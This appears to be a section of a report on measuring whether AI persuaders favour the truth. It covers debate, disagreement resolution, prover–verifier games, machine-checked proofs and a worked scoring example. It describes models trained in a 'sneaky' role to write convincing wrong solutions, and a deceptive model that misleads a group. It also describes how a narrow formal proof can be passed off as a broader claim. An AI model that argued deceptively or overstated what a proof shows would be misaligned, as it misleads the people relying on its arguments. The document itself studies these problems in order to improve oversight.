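If one persuader writes 300 words and the other 50, the longer message may win because it contains more. Models limited to roughly the length and speed of champion debaters argued only about as well as the debaters did, so comparisons without such a limit partly measure how much and how fast each side can write. An evaluator can set a word limit, ask for a fixed number of claims, or discard the extra ones. The claims should be distinct, because repetition strongly affected the models in the scheduling task.

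The effect of extra arguments varies between judges, so correcting the scores with a single formula is risky. In the legal cases where one advocate made more arguments than the other, small Qwen models sided with that advocate 57% to 59% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro did so only 43% to 45% of the time, so it more often favoured the advocate who made fewer.

Limiting both sides to the same amount of evidence or text can remove a real advantage of the truth. A true position often has more evidence behind it, and if each side may present only three facts, a persuader with thirty good ones must leave out twenty-seven. Some true answers also take longer to explain than the errors they correct. It is best to run the test both with and without the limits. A truth advantage that appears only without limits probably comes from the amount of evidence, while one that remains under equal limits must come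 from something else, such as the quality of the evidence.

This roughly doubles the cost again, and models follow word limits only loosely. The limited version also differs from the product people use, so the unlimited version is the right one for estimating how a chatbot will affect its users' beliefs.

### An opponent, or help with resolving a disagreement

An opponent can supply evidence that a persuader left out, so debate partly remedies omissions. It requires at least one additional capable model and more of the judge's time, and it does little about errors that both debaters share.

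*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that debate gives models the wrong incentive, because they must defend their position even after seeing that it is wrong. In the paper's alternative, two models that disagree try to find the crux, the premise or step that divides them. In each of up to five rounds, both models examine the crux, and each then keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A judge reads the discussion and decides.

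The team used 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which one adviser was right and the other wrong. The judges were two much weaker models.

| What the weak judge received | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|
| No help | 19.6% |
| A debate | 49.2% |
| Independent advice from both models | 57.0% |
| An attempt to resolve the disagreement | 62.1% |

Exactly one adviser was right each time, so a judge choosing by coin toss would have scored 50%. Debate therefore didn't help these judges choose between the two answers. Resolving the disagreement did better, but a judge that knew which adviser was stronger would have scored 64.6% by always following that adviser.

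The gain over debate also depended heavily on the advisers. It was 21 points with GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking, but only 4 with GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. For the second pair, independent advice was better than either kind of discussion. With stronger judges for that pair, debate was about three points ahead.

An evaluator who relies on this procedure is relying mostly on the advisers, because the judge contributes very little. The advisers eventually agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases, including the many where that answer was wrong. The procedure therefore catches mistakes that one adviser can explain to the other, but misses those that both end up accepting.

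Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are honest. *When Truth Is Distributed* (2026) shows how much this assumption matters. Each model in a group saw only part of the evidence and had to combine it with what the others reported. Grok 4.5 did best of the models tested when every member was honest. With one deceptive member, the share of its groups in which a majority found the truth fell by 79 percentage points, the largest drop of any model. Often the groups failed to reach a conclusion rather than adopting the lie.

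Disagreement resolution therefore suits two models that have each formed their own view. It can't replace debate in a test with assigned sides, because a persuader free to adopt the other answer is no longer defending its own.

### Training a persuader to be checkable

Prover–verifier games are meant to change the arguments themselves so that even a weak judge can check them. In 2024, Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues applied the idea to school mathematics. A model called the prover is assigned to write either a correct solution (the "helpful" role) or a convincing wrong one (the "sneaky" role). A smaller model, the verifier, learns to tell the two apart. The prover then trains against the improved verifier, and the process repeats.

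The aim is a verifier that accepts every right solution the prover gives (completeness) and rejects every wrong solution (soundness). In the terms used for persuasion, true answers would convince such a verifier 100% of the time and false ones never would, a truth advantage of 100 points.

After this training, the prover reached an accuracy of 60%, compared with 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kirchner and colleagues called this gap the legibility tax. One explanation is that the prover had to learn correctness and legibility at once, and could score higher with the verifier by writing simple solutions than by finding correct ones.

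In *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, Kim and Lee (2026) train one model, the solver, only to get the right answer. A second model, the translator, rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, and must keep the solver's answer. The translator also plays the sneaky role in half of its training. The solver scored 57.0% on school mathematics and the translated solutions scored 56.9%, while a prover trained with a method similar to the 2024 one scored 22.3%. Kim and Lee add that their version of the older method did not let the prover reason before writing, which may have made that method look worse than it is.

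The translator reduces the loss of accuracy, but whether it makes solutions easier for people to check is unknown, because Kim and Lee did not test that. They report only that the solutions tended to become shorter and more structured. The models were small and old, and the training needed the right answer to every problem. A translator has to keep the solver's answer, so it can't correct a wrong solution, but it could make the error easier for an evaluator to find.

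### Machine-checked proof

In mathematics and some parts of programming, a persuader can replace its argument with a proof that a computer checks. A short, trusted program called a proof checker accepts the proof only if every step follows from the ones before it. Sounding confident, repeating claims or presenting them in a particular order does not affect the result. Of all these methods, only machine-checked proof can establish a conclusion without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument.

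Writing machine-checkable proofs used to be too slow for most purposes, but language models have changed that. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written such proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. A team of Claude agents also produced a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in just under two weeks. According to Anthropic, this took about six billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

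A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a claim as written in the checker's formal language, but not that this formal statement means what people think it means. For Fermat's theorem, Anthropic compared the formal statement with the one in Mathlib, a large shared library of formal mathematics, to make sure they were the same. Most claims have no accepted formal version to compare with.

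Suppose a bank asks for proof that its software never loses customers' money, and a model proves that the total of all balances stays the same after every transfer. The proof is correct, but a program that sends every payment to the wrong person would also keep the total the same. A similarly narrow result from the October project establishes that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on inputs up to a set size. Anyone who shortens this to "the library is secure" claims much more than the proof establishes.

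The software can also differ from what the proof describes. Category Labs, which used formal verification on its own code, reports that proofs about a design missed faults where the program departed from that design. Proofs about the code itself did better, and one exposed a problem that an ordinary review by Claude had missed.

The remaining opportunity for deception is in the translation between the formal statement and the plain-language claim, so the evaluator should spend their time checking that translation. Reading one statement carefully is much less work than checking a proof of thousands of lines. But nobody can write such a statement for most of what people argue about, from minimum wages to election candidates.

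### A worked evaluation

The following example uses invented results and combines the two-sided test with separate scoring of refusals. An evaluator has 200 questions, each with one true and one false answer. Models A and B argue both sides of every question, which makes 800 conversations. Each conversation has a new listener who starts out believing the answer the model argues against. Listeners on the two sides are equally confident on average. A listener counts as convinced if they switch to the answer the model was assigned. All conversations have the same length limit.

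| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True side, convinced | 150 of 200 | 170 of 200 |
| False side, declined to argue | 10 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| False side, convinced when it did argue | 133 of 190 | 64 of 80 |

Neither model refused to argue a true side, and no listener switched after a refusal. Model A therefore refused to argue the false side 5% of the time, and model B refused 60% of the time.

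Counting refusals as failures describes the models as the public would meet them. Model A convinces 75% of listeners when it is right and 133 of 200, or 66.5%, when it is wrong. Model B convinces 85% and 32%. So

truth advantage of A = 75 − 66.5 = 8.5 points, and evidential value = 75 / 66.5 = 1.13

truth advantage of B = 85 − 32 = 53 points, and evidential value = 85 / 32 = 2.66

Model B looks like a much better guide to the truth than model A. If each model argues for the true side half the time, a listener convinced by B has a 73% chance of being right, compared with 53% for A.

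When refusals are left out, Model A convinces 70% of listeners when it is wrong and Model B convinces 80%. Both then have a truth advantage of 5 points and an evidential value of about 1.07, so nearly all of B's apparent advantage came from refusing to argue.

Even this comparison favors B, because its two success rates come from different questions. Its 85% rate for the true side covers all 200 questions, but its 80% rate for the false side covers only the 80 whose false side it agreed to defend. It may well have declined the most obvious falsehoods, for which the true side is easy to argue. The evaluator should therefore count only the true-side conversations on questions where the model argued both sides. Suppose A convinced 142 of 190 listeners of the truth on those questions, and B convinced 60 of 80.

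| How the evaluator counts | A: truth advantage | A: evidential value | B: truth advantage | B: evidential value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals count as failures | 8.5 points | 1.13 | 53 points | 2.66 |
| Refusals left out | 5 points | 1.07 | 5 points | 1.06 |
| Only questions argued both ways | 4.7 points | 1.07 | −5 points | 0.94 |

On the questions where B would argue either side, it was slightly more convincing when it argued for the wrong one. If someone bypassed its refusals, the evaluator would have no reason to expect the 53-point advantage to remain.

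The small differences need a margin of error before anybody relies on them. If a model convinces a share p of n listeners when it is right and a share q of m listeners when it is wrong, the 95% margin is roughly

1.96 × √(p × (1 − p) / n + q × (1 − q) / m)

For A with refusals left out, this gives a margin of about 9 points, so its advantage of 5 could easily be zero. For B on the 80 questions argued both ways, the margin is 13 points, so its disadvantage of 5 could be an advantage. Only B's 53 points are clearly different from zero. To detect a truth advantage of 5 points at these success rates, the evaluator would need about 600 conversations on each side, or three listeners per side for every question. Even this estimate is slightly low, because conversations about the same question aren't fully independent.
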